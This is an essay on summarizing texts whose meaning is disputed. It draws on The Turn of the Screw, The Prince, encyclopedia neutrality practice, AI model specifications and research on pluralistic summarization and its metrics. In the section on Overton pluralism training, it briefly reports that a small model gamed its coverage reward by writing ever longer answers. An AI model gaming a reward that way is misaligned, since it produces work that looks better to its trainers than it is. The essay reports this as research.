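Encyclopedia editors have long faced this problem, and they usually describe disputes without taking a side. They attribute seriously contested claims to the people who make them and state uncontested facts directly. By these rules, a summary of James's *The Turn of the Screw* should attribute the hauntings but state Miles's death as fact.

Editors also give each view space in proportion to its support. A common rule of thumb is that a majority view should be easy to find in standard reference works, and a significant minority view should have prominent supporters the writer can name. Editors leave out a view that almost nobody holds, even if it might be true.

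Some of their advice about wording also applies to summaries. "Claimed" suggests that a speaker may be lying, while "said" doesn't. An editor who sees "many people think" should ask which people, and how many. The placement of a dispute matters too, because readers tend to take the main account as fact and anything in a separate section on controversies as doubtful. A summary that narrates the hauntings as events and adds "some critics disagree" at the end therefore favors the reading in which the ghosts are real.

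These rules work less well for some summaries because measuring support by prominence favors established views. When Edna Kenton first argued that the governess imagined the ghosts, the rule would have justified leaving Kenton's reading out of a summary.

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version had a section called "Assume an objective point of view". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes its core idea as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". For a novel, this comes close to what encyclopedia editors do, and it raises the same question of which viewpoints are significant.

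On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized the Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two of them bear most directly on disputed texts:

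- Honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. This covers the model's own doubts, but a model could be confident that James's ghosts are real and a reader would still benefit from knowing that critics disagree.
- Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is a better reason to mention a dispute, because a reader who knows about one can look into it.

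If a user asks for just the plot in two sentences, faithfulness to human intent could be a reason to leave out a dispute. The values alone don't determine how much of a short summary should go to a dispute the user didn't ask about.

OpenAI also clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements. If a user asks for a summary that explains the governess's madness, the premise that she is mad is neither plainly false nor unsupported. The model takes a side in the critics' dispute whether it corrects the user or accepts the premise. It can stay neutral by attributing the explanation to the critics who hold that view: "Critics who think she is mad point to her infatuation with her employer."

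The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one, so the earlier approach to viewpoints probably still broadly applies. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Disputed texts are often difficult cases. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance in the same update, which presumably leaves the choice between words like "says" and "claims" to the model.

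Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude models should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and use neutral wording, but this doesn't justify false balance. This guidance mainly concerns political and moral controversies, so applying it to a novel or a treaty requires some inference.

### Six ways to signal a dispute

A writer who decides not to settle a dispute can choose among several forms, and most of them can be combined.

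| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the text's own words | Resolution 242 calls for withdrawal "from territories occupied" | Fails if the author is being ironic or the evidence runs through a whole book |
| Attribute the statement | "The governess says that she sees ghosts" | Fails if the dispute is about whether the author was sincere |
| Name the dispute in a clause | "Critics disagree about whether the ghosts exist" | Doesn't explain why they disagree |
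| Give the rival readings with their evidence | "Believers cite Mrs. Grose's recognition of Quint, while skeptics reply that nobody else clearly sees him" | Takes many words |
| Declare the standpoint | "This summary follows the critics who think the ghosts are real" | Gives little help to a reader who skips the notice |
| List the disputed points separately | A note after the summary | Readers may never look at it |

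Razeghi has developed detailed versions of the last three. To declare a standpoint, a system would have a written record, which he calls an *artificial horizon*, of the sources, scope and values behind its answers. Users could see the record, challenge the choices in it and switch to a different one. One of his examples is a tool that gives romantic, political and deconstructive readings of a Shakespeare sonnet. A similar tool for James could offer one summary labeled "read as a ghost story" and another labeled "read as a story of delusion". The labels would be accurate, though a hurried reader might look at only one version.

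For a separate list, Razeghi proposes an *ambiguity register*. Each entry identifies the exact place where the text leaves something open, gives at least two readings of it, and has a consequence for the rest of the summary: any later claim that depends on the choice has to be marked as conditional. An entry for James's novella might look like this:

- *Place:* Mrs. Grose recognizes Peter Quint from the governess's description.
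- *Reading A:* The governess has seen a dead man.
- *Reading B:* The governess has learned what Quint looked like, perhaps through inquiries that she doesn't narrate.
- *Claims that depend on it:* Quint's ghost threatens Miles; the governess is right to fear for the children.

The last line is the most useful part. A summary could describe the recognition as open to interpretation and then state in the next sentence that the governess saves Flora from the ghosts, and the register would show the contradiction.

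Razeghi also counts two readings as different only if they lead to different conclusions that matter to the user, rest on different evidence, or depend on different assumptions. "The ghosts are real" and "the house is haunted" do not meet this test, so a summary that offered both would be giving one reading while appearing to give two. If a reading has neither evidence nor stated assumptions behind it, the system should label it a hypothesis and not present it as equal to the others.

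Razeghi's test, which is based on evidence, would admit a well-supported reading that only one person holds. Encyclopedia editors would exclude that reading because they go by prominence. For a famous novel, prominence is a reasonable way to save space, since critics have had plenty of time to notice a good argument. For a policy document too new to have critics, only the evidence test is available. However, Razeghi doesn't test whether his proposals help readers.

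### "The Turn of the Screw" in 25, 60 and 150 words

The novella is a useful trial because its dispute affects almost every event. Even 25 words leave room to mention it:

> A governess becomes convinced that two ghosts are threatening the children in her care. One child dies. Critics disagree about whether the ghosts exist.

The clause about critics takes up seven words, more than a quarter of the summary, so the summary omits all the characters' names. The clause is worth the space here, because a newcomer can do without the name Miles but would otherwise have no idea that anyone doubts the governess. Some readers may take "becomes convinced" as a hint that she is deluded, but this is less serious because the final clause shows that the question is open.

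At 60 words, there is room for one important fact on each side and for the three main positions:

> A governess says that she sees the ghosts of two former employees and that they want the children, Miles and Flora. The housekeeper recognizes a dead man from the governess's description but never sees a ghost. Miles dies in the governess's arms. Some critics think the ghosts are real, some think she imagines them, and others think James made the question unanswerable.

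The second sentence contains both facts. The summary mentions the critics last, but nothing before that needs correcting, because the earlier sentences never state that there are ghosts.

A version of 150 words can explain the disagreement:

> A young governess takes charge of two orphans, Miles and Flora, whose uncle has told her never to trouble him. She describes a strange man to the housekeeper, Mrs. Grose, who recognizes him as Peter Quint, a dead valet. The governess also reports seeing a woman across the lake, whom she takes for the previous governess, now dead. She concludes that both are ghosts who want the children. Later, at the lake, Flora says she sees nobody, and Mrs. Grose sees nothing. Miles dies in the governess's arms. Critics still disagree about whether the ghosts are real. Some believe they are, because Mrs. Grose recognized Quint from the governess's description and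 nothing suggests that the governess had heard of him. Edmund Wilson and other skeptics argue that nobody else definitely sees a ghost, and that the governess is infatuated with the uncle and was daydreaming about him before the first sighting. Many later critics think James built the story to support both readings.

Small changes would make this version one-sided. Shortening "Flora says she sees nobody" to "Flora sees nobody" would settle an important point, since the governess believes that Flora can see Miss Jessel and is hiding it. "Before Quint first appeared" would present the ghost as a fact in a sentence about the skeptics' case. Writing that the skeptics "point out", rather than "argue", that the governess is infatuated would imply that they are right.

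Both camps could still object to what this version leaves out. Believers might want Mrs. Grose's "I believe", or James's own description of the book as a ghost story. Wilson would want his explanation of how the governess could have known about Quint. The omissions are about equal on each side, but someone else could reasonably have chosen different evidence.

A reader who wants only the plot can stop after the first paragraph without learning one side's version of it. This is better than the usual arrangement in study guides, where a plot summary often states as fact what the analysis later treats as open to dispute.

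### False balance

Mentioning a dispute can mislead readers about how much support each side has. For example, "Critics disagree about whether the villains are the ghosts or Mrs. Grose" is true, since Solomon is a critic who disagreed with the others, but it makes his theory sound like half of the debate.

The best remedy is to say how much support a reading has, claiming only what the writer can back up. "Eric Solomon argued that Mrs. Grose is the villain" suggests one person's view. "Many later critics think James built the story to support both readings" is safe because several are easy to name. "Most critics" would require a count, and there doesn't seem to be a recent one. On a scientific question, a writer can often cite a survey of experts or a joint statement by professional bodies, but literary critics rarely produce either.

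False balance is a stronger objection when one reading has much better evidence. A summary that gives two unequal cases the same number of words and no comment may be less accurate than one that takes a side. The summarizer can avoid this by saying which case is stronger and presenting that as a judgment. The dispute about Defoe's pamphlet is over, so a summary of the pamphlet doesn't need this caution.

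### Clutter

Critics of James also disagree about why Miles's school expelled him, whether Flora is lying and what kills Miles. A summary that flagged all of these points would be tiring to read and would make the main dispute hard to find.

When a text raises several disputes, it helps to identify the one the others depend on. In *The Turn of the Screw*, a reader who believes in the ghosts will probably think Flora is lying at the lake, and one who doesn't will probably believe her. A summary that explains the dispute over the ghosts therefore prepares the reader for the dispute about Flora. The summary can list minor disputes separately or avoid settling them.

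More explanation doesn't always give readers more control. Razeghi uses the term *false transparency* for long rationales and displays that look open but don't help anyone check the assumptions or challenge the result. A summary with many hedges and no evidence has the same fault. Another reason to be brief is that, in the poetry experiment by Zhi and colleagues, some participants who could see three interpretations felt they had nothing left to add.

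### When the user wants a verdict

When a person knows about the dispute and asks which side is right, it is evasive to reply only that "critics disagree." The philosophers Ye and colleagues interviewed complained about this kind of caution.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest simple controls that let people switch between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives". They also want interfaces to present answers as proposals and to encourage questions such as "What else might this mean?" The controls would let users choose, but only if they know that a text is disputed, so the ordinary summary still has to mention the dispute.

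A direct answer about James's novella might be: "The ghosts are probably real, because nobody has convincingly explained how else the governess could describe Quint. The best evidence against this is that nobody else clearly sees them." A skeptic could give the opposite answer in the same form. Either way, the user gets a position to argue with.

The answer to a question about a policy document may depend on a choice that isn't the model's to make. Suppose a diplomat asks how much territory Resolution 242 requires Israel to leave. The French text supports a full withdrawal more clearly than the English, so a useful answer would explain what the resolution requires under each wording. If the diplomat then asks which wording should prevail, the model can give an opinion and its reasons, but it should add that governments have disagreed about this since 1967.

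## Can models be made to keep rival readings, and how can this be checked?

The easiest way to get a summary that leaves a dispute open is to ask for one. For *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), researchers had models summarize conflicting Wikipedia accounts of history. A prompt that told the model to preserve conflicts scored well for neutrality, naming sources and keeping disagreements visible. If one account reports 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, the model should give both figures, since an average would match neither source. The researchers add that reporting a conflict doesn't make both sides equally credible, because one may be pseudohistory.

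In that study, the prompt included the conflicting accounts. A user who uploads a novel doesn't usually upload its critics too, so the model has to recognize a dispute before it can preserve it. Other researchers have gone beyond prompting and changed how a model plans, selects or learns its answers. They worked with film reviews, political opinion articles and short descriptions of moral choices, but none tested their methods on a long text with documented rival readings.

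### Combining opinions before writing

Models may blur disagreements because they have to work out what a group thinks while also writing the summary. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) separated these two tasks, using about 94 short reviews for each of 914 films.

1. A model reads each review and records whether the critic liked or disliked each of seven aspects, such as the plot, the performances and the pacing.
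2. A formula combines the critics' opinions into one verdict per aspect. No language model takes part in this step.
3. A model turns each verdict into a sentence and then combines the sentences into a paragraph.

The formula picks the verdicts that disagree least with the critics as a group. For one aspect, let w be a possible verdict (1 for good, 0 for bad) and cᵢ the opinion of critic i. The total disagreement is

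D(w) = |w − c₁| + |w − c₂| + … + |w − cₙ|,

and the formula chooses the w with the smaller D. If there is a tie, it averages the two and reports a mixed verdict.

GPT-4.1 then scored the summaries from 0 to 10 for how clearly they expressed disagreement among the critics. The table compares summaries that models wrote directly from the reviews with summaries they wrote from the combined verdicts. Both kinds were written using a similar prompt for combining material.

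| Model | From the reviews | From the combined verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.77 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.75 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.35 |

The method helped the two Llama models, which sometimes produced computer code instead of a summary when given all the reviews at once. It made little difference to the Qwen models and made GPT-5 worse.

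The formula also has a flaw that would be serious for disputed readings. Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative to majority voting, but if every critic is simply for or against, it gives the same result as a majority vote on each aspect. Suppose 60 critics like a film's plot and 34 don't. The verdict "good" has a total disagreement of 34 and "bad" has 60, so the formula gives "good", and the model that writes the summary gets no information about the 34. The summaries may have scored well anyway because they contrast one aspect with another. In one, strong performances and visuals can't make up for an underdeveloped plot, which sounds like a disagreement even though a single critic could believe all of it.

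If six critics of *The Turn of the Screw* thought the ghosts were real and four thought the governess imagined them, the formula would return "the ghosts are real". To suit disputed texts, the second step would have to record who holds each reading and on what evidence, instead of choosing between them. The first step would also need a new source of opinions. A developer could supply published criticism of a famous book, but for a new policy paper, several models or people would first have to argue for separate readings.

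### Choosing among several drafts

A model that usually writes one-sided summaries may occasionally write a fair one, so it can help to generate several drafts, score them and keep the best. This is called *reranking*. Ri, Deas and McKeown tested it in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), using sets of left-wing and right-wing opinion articles on the same topic. The model had to summarize one side's view, and a good summary would include that side's main points and nothing from its opponents.

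Llama 3.1 8B wrote nine summaries of each set of articles, and a second model, Qwen2.5 14B, scored them for coverage and faithfulness and selected the best. The team also used direct preference optimization, which trained Llama on pairs of summaries to write more like the higher-scoring one. People then checked which of the articles' key points each summary included.

| Method | Share of the side's key points included | Share of the summary's key points that came from that side |
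|---|---|---|
| One draft | 0.347 | 0.642 |
| Best of nine drafts | 0.410 | 0.673 |
| Training on scored drafts | 0.437 | 0.724 |

The gains are modest, and even the trained model left out more key points than it included (2.5 against 1.7 on average). Having copies of the model debate each other, or the model criticize and revise its own draft, helped less than reranking. The prompts for these methods did not include a specific instruction to preserve a conflict, so the result doesn't contradict the Wikipedia finding.

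This scoring would work badly on a disputed book, because it treats anything from the other side as an error. A developer could run the method once for each reading, to get the best short cases for and against the ghosts, and then combine the two. Alternatively, the scoring model could reward drafts that leave the dispute open.

Reranking can only select what the model has written. If each draft has a 5% chance of mentioning the dispute over James's ghosts, and the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of nine mentions it is

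1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%.

At 20% per draft, the chance would be 87%. Drafts by the same model tend to resemble each other, so the true chance is probably lower.

### Rewarding several views in one answer

Training could make a model more likely to mention rival views. The *Overton window* is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable at a given time, and *Overton pluralism* is the goal of presenting several defensible views from that range in one answer. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models toward this goal with short descriptions of social situations. Each description came with at least five views, most of them written by another model and reviewed by people.

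1. The model first learns a format from about 16,000 examples: a list of views, followed by a summary of them.
2. It writes a group of answers about each situation.
3. A program that compares the meanings of sentences matches the views in each answer to the reference views. Each reference view can have only one match, so two paraphrases of the same view don't both count.
4. Each answer earns up to 1.5 points for the share of reference views it covers, up to 0.3 for views that differ from one another, and up to 0.2 for following the format.
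5. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that beat their group's average.

After this training, Qwen3 8B scored 47.2 out of 100 for how well its answers matched the reference views. The untrained version scored 27.3 when prompted to give several views, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with that kind of prompt. On a separate benchmark of political and social questions, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher (0.441 against 0.428), so some of the gain probably came from learning the style of the training data.

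When Fu and colleagues removed the points for distinct views, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to raise its coverage by writing longer and longer answers. On situations with five views, the match with the reference views fell from 54.6 to 43.7 when they gave distinctness as much weight as coverage.

This training would cause two problems with books. First, none of the rewards penalizes an invented view that differs from the others, so a model could add a theory that Miles murdered Quint to the documented readings of James's novella without penalty. Second, every training example had at least five views, so the model got no practice with questions that have one answer. It might learn to give five opinions even on a settled question, such as what Quint's job was. Training for disputed texts would have to include settled questions, reward plain answers to them, and penalize unsupported readings.

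The comparison program would also need work to distinguish sentences that share most of their words but express rival readings, such as "James makes it clear that the ghosts are real" and "James makes it unclear whether the ghosts are real."

### Coverage and validity

Researchers need a way to measure whether any of these methods works. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, distinguishes Overton pluralism from two other goals. *Steerable* pluralism means a model can faithfully adopt a viewpoint on request, such as summarizing James's book as a ghost story. *Distributional* pluralism means a model gives each answer as often as people do. Distributional pluralism is the wrong goal for summaries of disputed texts. If 60% of critics believed in the ghosts, a model could match them by calling the ghosts real in 60% of its summaries and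 imaginary in the rest, but every reader would get a one-sided summary.

For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity. As formulas for readings, these are

coverage = documented readings mentioned / all documented readings,

validity = documented readings mentioned / all readings mentioned.

Suppose researchers have documented five readings of Machiavelli's *The Prince*: sincere advice, a satire, a warning to free people, a trap for the Medici, and a technical manual for anyone to use. A summary mentions three readings: that the book is sincere advice, that it is a satire, and that it is secretly about chess. Two of the three are documented, so coverage is 2/5 = 0.4 and validity is 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

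Without a validity measure, a model could raise its score by inventing readings until some matched. Evaluators also have to merge duplicates. If the summary called the book both "a satire" and "an ironic work", and the evaluator counted these as two documented readings, validity would rise to 3/4 without the summary adding a new reading.

The scores depend on who makes the list of readings. If someone argued that a technical manual is just one kind of sincere advice, there would be four documented readings, and the same summary's coverage would rise to 0.5. Critics supply the list for famous works, and ordinary readers might do so for less studied books. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) extracts perspectives from people's book reviews and compares them with what models write. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes this method as grouping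 similar opinions from individual sentences, then looking at how reviewers combine them. But reviews mostly record whether people liked a book, so researchers would have to separate opinions about quality from accounts of meaning.

### A perfect score for a one-sided summary

Coverage and validity record which readings a summary mentions but not how it presents them. Consider these two sentences about *The Prince*, scored against the same five readings:

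| Summary | Coverage | Validity | Leaves the dispute open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The book is sincere advice, though some have imagined it to be a satire, a warning, a trap or a neutral manual." | 1 | 1 | No |
| "Scholars disagree about whether the book is sincere advice or a satire." | 0.4 | 1 | Yes |

The first sentence gets perfect scores even though it states one reading as fact and dismisses the others with the word "imagined". The second is fairer on the central question but scores less than half as high on coverage. Coverage also gives every reading equal weight, so a fringe theory that a short summary should omit counts as much as a reading that dozens of scholars defend.

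Research on political questions also suggests that mentioning more views does not necessarily make a model more even-handed. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) discusses OvertonScore, a coverage measure that its developers based on a study with 1,208 participants. The score always improves as an answer adds perspectives, even though a longer answer is harder to read and adding one group's view can reduce another group's approval. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), OvertonScore has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality.

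A third score could cover the gap:

settling rate = disputed points stated as fact / disputed points mentioned.

The first sentence in the table would have a settling rate of 1 and the second a rate of 0. Someone has to judge what counts as stating a reading as fact, which is harder than checking whether a reading appears. The Ambiguity Rewrite Metric, which has a model rewrite unclear claims, might detect some cases, but a person who knows the dispute would be more reliable.

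### Comparing meanings with a human summary

Perez, Bhaduri and Chadha (2026), in *Simulating Meaning, Nevermore! Introducing ICR*, wanted a measure that would notice when a summary uses the right words but gets the meaning wrong. Their Inductive Conceptual Rating (ICR) has four steps:

1. Several researchers analyze the source texts and agree on the main themes.
2. They list the concepts in their own summary and, separately, those in the model's summary.
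3. They compare the lists and mark which concepts match, which are missing and which the model added.
4. They divide the number of correct decisions by the number of all decisions. When nobody has listed concepts that both summaries rightly left out, this is the number of matches divided by the number of different concepts in the two lists.

In their example, people find four concepts in a text about climate change. The model includes three of them, misses one and adds a false claim about carbon taxes, so the ICR is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. ICR counts missing and invented readings together, so the summary of *The Prince* that mentioned chess would get 2 / (2 + 3 + 1) ≈ 0.33.

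Perez and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro on five sets of 50 to 800 survey comments about work. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.76, and people scored between 0.86 and 1.00. Claude's lowest score came on a set where its summary got 0.91 on a standard measure of wording similarity, which is good evidence that similar wording doesn't guarantee similar meaning.

The gap between people and models is less informative, because the researchers based the standard for a correct answer on the same human analysis that produced the human summaries. ICR in its present form is also poorly suited to disputed texts. The researchers settle their differences in the first step, so the standard contains one agreed interpretation. If they agreed that the governess was mad, a summary that left the question open would lose points. Since ICR records only whether a concept is present,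 "the ghosts are real" and "some critics think the ghosts are real" could both count as a match.

### Judging the support for a reading

A literary scholar can reject an interpretation and still recognize that it is well argued. *From annotation to reasoning*, the proposal for benchmarks that literary scholars help to write, therefore has experts judge three things separately about a model's answer: whether it contains errors, such as an invented quotation; how well the evidence supports the reading and how the answer treats alternatives; and how plausible the expert finds the reading.

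Scoring plausibility and support separately would help with James's *The Turn of the Screw*. A judge who doubts that the ghosts are real could give a summary of the case for them a low mark for plausibility but a high mark for support if the summary made good use of Mrs. Grose's recognition of Quint. With a single score, nobody could tell whether a low mark meant that the summary was careless or that the judge disagreed with the reading.

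The proposal also covers readings that are compatible. In Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", the narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the new Jerusalem. One reader might connect this with her approaching death, and another might enjoy the comedy of a practical woman inspecting heaven. Both can be right, so experts should grade each reading separately. They should divide a total of 100% between readings only when those readings can't both be true, such as the ghosts in a story being real or imaginary.

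Experts would then challenge the model to see whether it revises its answer. A good model should change a reading in response to a sound objection and keep it when someone merely disagrees. This test guards against a model that has learned to sound cautious but abandons any claim under pressure. The proposal has no results yet. According to the proposal, researchers still need to test whether experts can reliably separate how well a reading is supported from whether they agree with it.

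More broadly, Kommers and colleagues propose in *Computational Hermeneutics* that evaluations of interpretation should be iterative, include people, and measure the cultural context as well as the model's output. For summaries, an evaluator could ask a follow-up question such as "Could the governess be wrong?", find out what readers believe after reading the summary, and consider why they wanted it.

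These are sensible additions to any test, but they are not a complete test on their own. Kommers and colleagues provide no scores or experiments, and they doubt that a comprehensive set of tasks could capture cultural work. A narrower test can avoid that objection, because judges can often agree that a summary states a disputed point as fact even if they disagree about the point.

### A direct test

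A direct test of disputed readings in long texts would need three groups of texts.

| Texts | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and disputed | *The Turn of the Screw*, *The Prince* | To see whether models settle well-documented disputes |
| Little known and disputed | A forgotten novel with a doubtful narrator | To see whether they do so without having read the critics |
| Settled | Defoe's pamphlet against the Dissenters | To see whether they invent doubt |

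Since nobody has documented disputes about the little-known texts, several experts would have to read each one independently. A point would count as disputed only if at least two experts supported each reading with evidence from the text.

The test could then proceed as follows:

1. Before anyone sees a summary, experts from rival schools list the disputed points, the evidence for each reading and some points that everyone accepts. Each school checks that the list states its own reading fairly.
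2. Several models summarize every text at fixed lengths, once with a plain request and once with an instruction to preserve disputes.
3. People write summaries of the same lengths. Some should be specialists and others good writers who haven't studied the text.
4. Judges from each school read the summaries without knowing who wrote them. For each disputed point, they mark whether the summary states one reading as fact, leaves the point open or omits it. For each accepted point, they mark whether the summary states it plainly or presents it as doubtful.
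5. The researchers publish every judge's marks along with the totals. Najera and colleagues make a similar recommendation for public comments, where they want evaluators to keep each labeler's reading and record who produced it.

The marks on accepted points would give a false-doubt rate. Without it, a model could get a perfect settling rate by hedging every sentence.

The little-known texts would help show whether models settle disputed points because they remember criticism. Suppose models settled 60% of the disputed points in famous texts and 30% in little-known ones, while human writers settled 35% and 30%. The rate for famous texts would then be 30 points higher for models but only 5 points higher for people. The 25-point difference would suggest that models were repeating what they had learned about the famous texts. People may remember criticism too, so the researchers should ask the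 writers what they already knew.

Such a test would have to be fairly large. With 15 famous and 15 little-known texts and four disputes in each text, each group would have 60 disputes. Even if these were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 18 percentage points between the groups. Disputes within one text are often connected, so the real threshold would be higher. Extra summaries of the same texts wouldn't solve this, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of texts.

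Judges from rival schools might see bias against their own side everywhere. To check for this, the researchers could mix in a few summaries deliberately slanted toward each side. If a judge noticed only the slants against her own school, her judgments of the other summaries would be unreliable.

The judging would be manageable. If each of the 30 disputed texts had ten summaries by models and three by people, four judges rating every summary would make 1,560 judgments. At five minutes each, that is 130 hours of work, probably much less than the experts would spend reading the little-known books.

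Automated judges could make later tests cheaper, but researchers would have to validate them first. Ri and colleagues did this for their own task by constructing 370 summaries with known omissions and errors. A language model's coverage ratings correlated at 0.71 with the true scores, compared with 0.47 for a common measure of word overlap. To test a judge on disputed readings, researchers could take a fair summary of James, change "the governess says that she sees a ghost" to "the governess sees a ghost", and check whether the judge detects the change.
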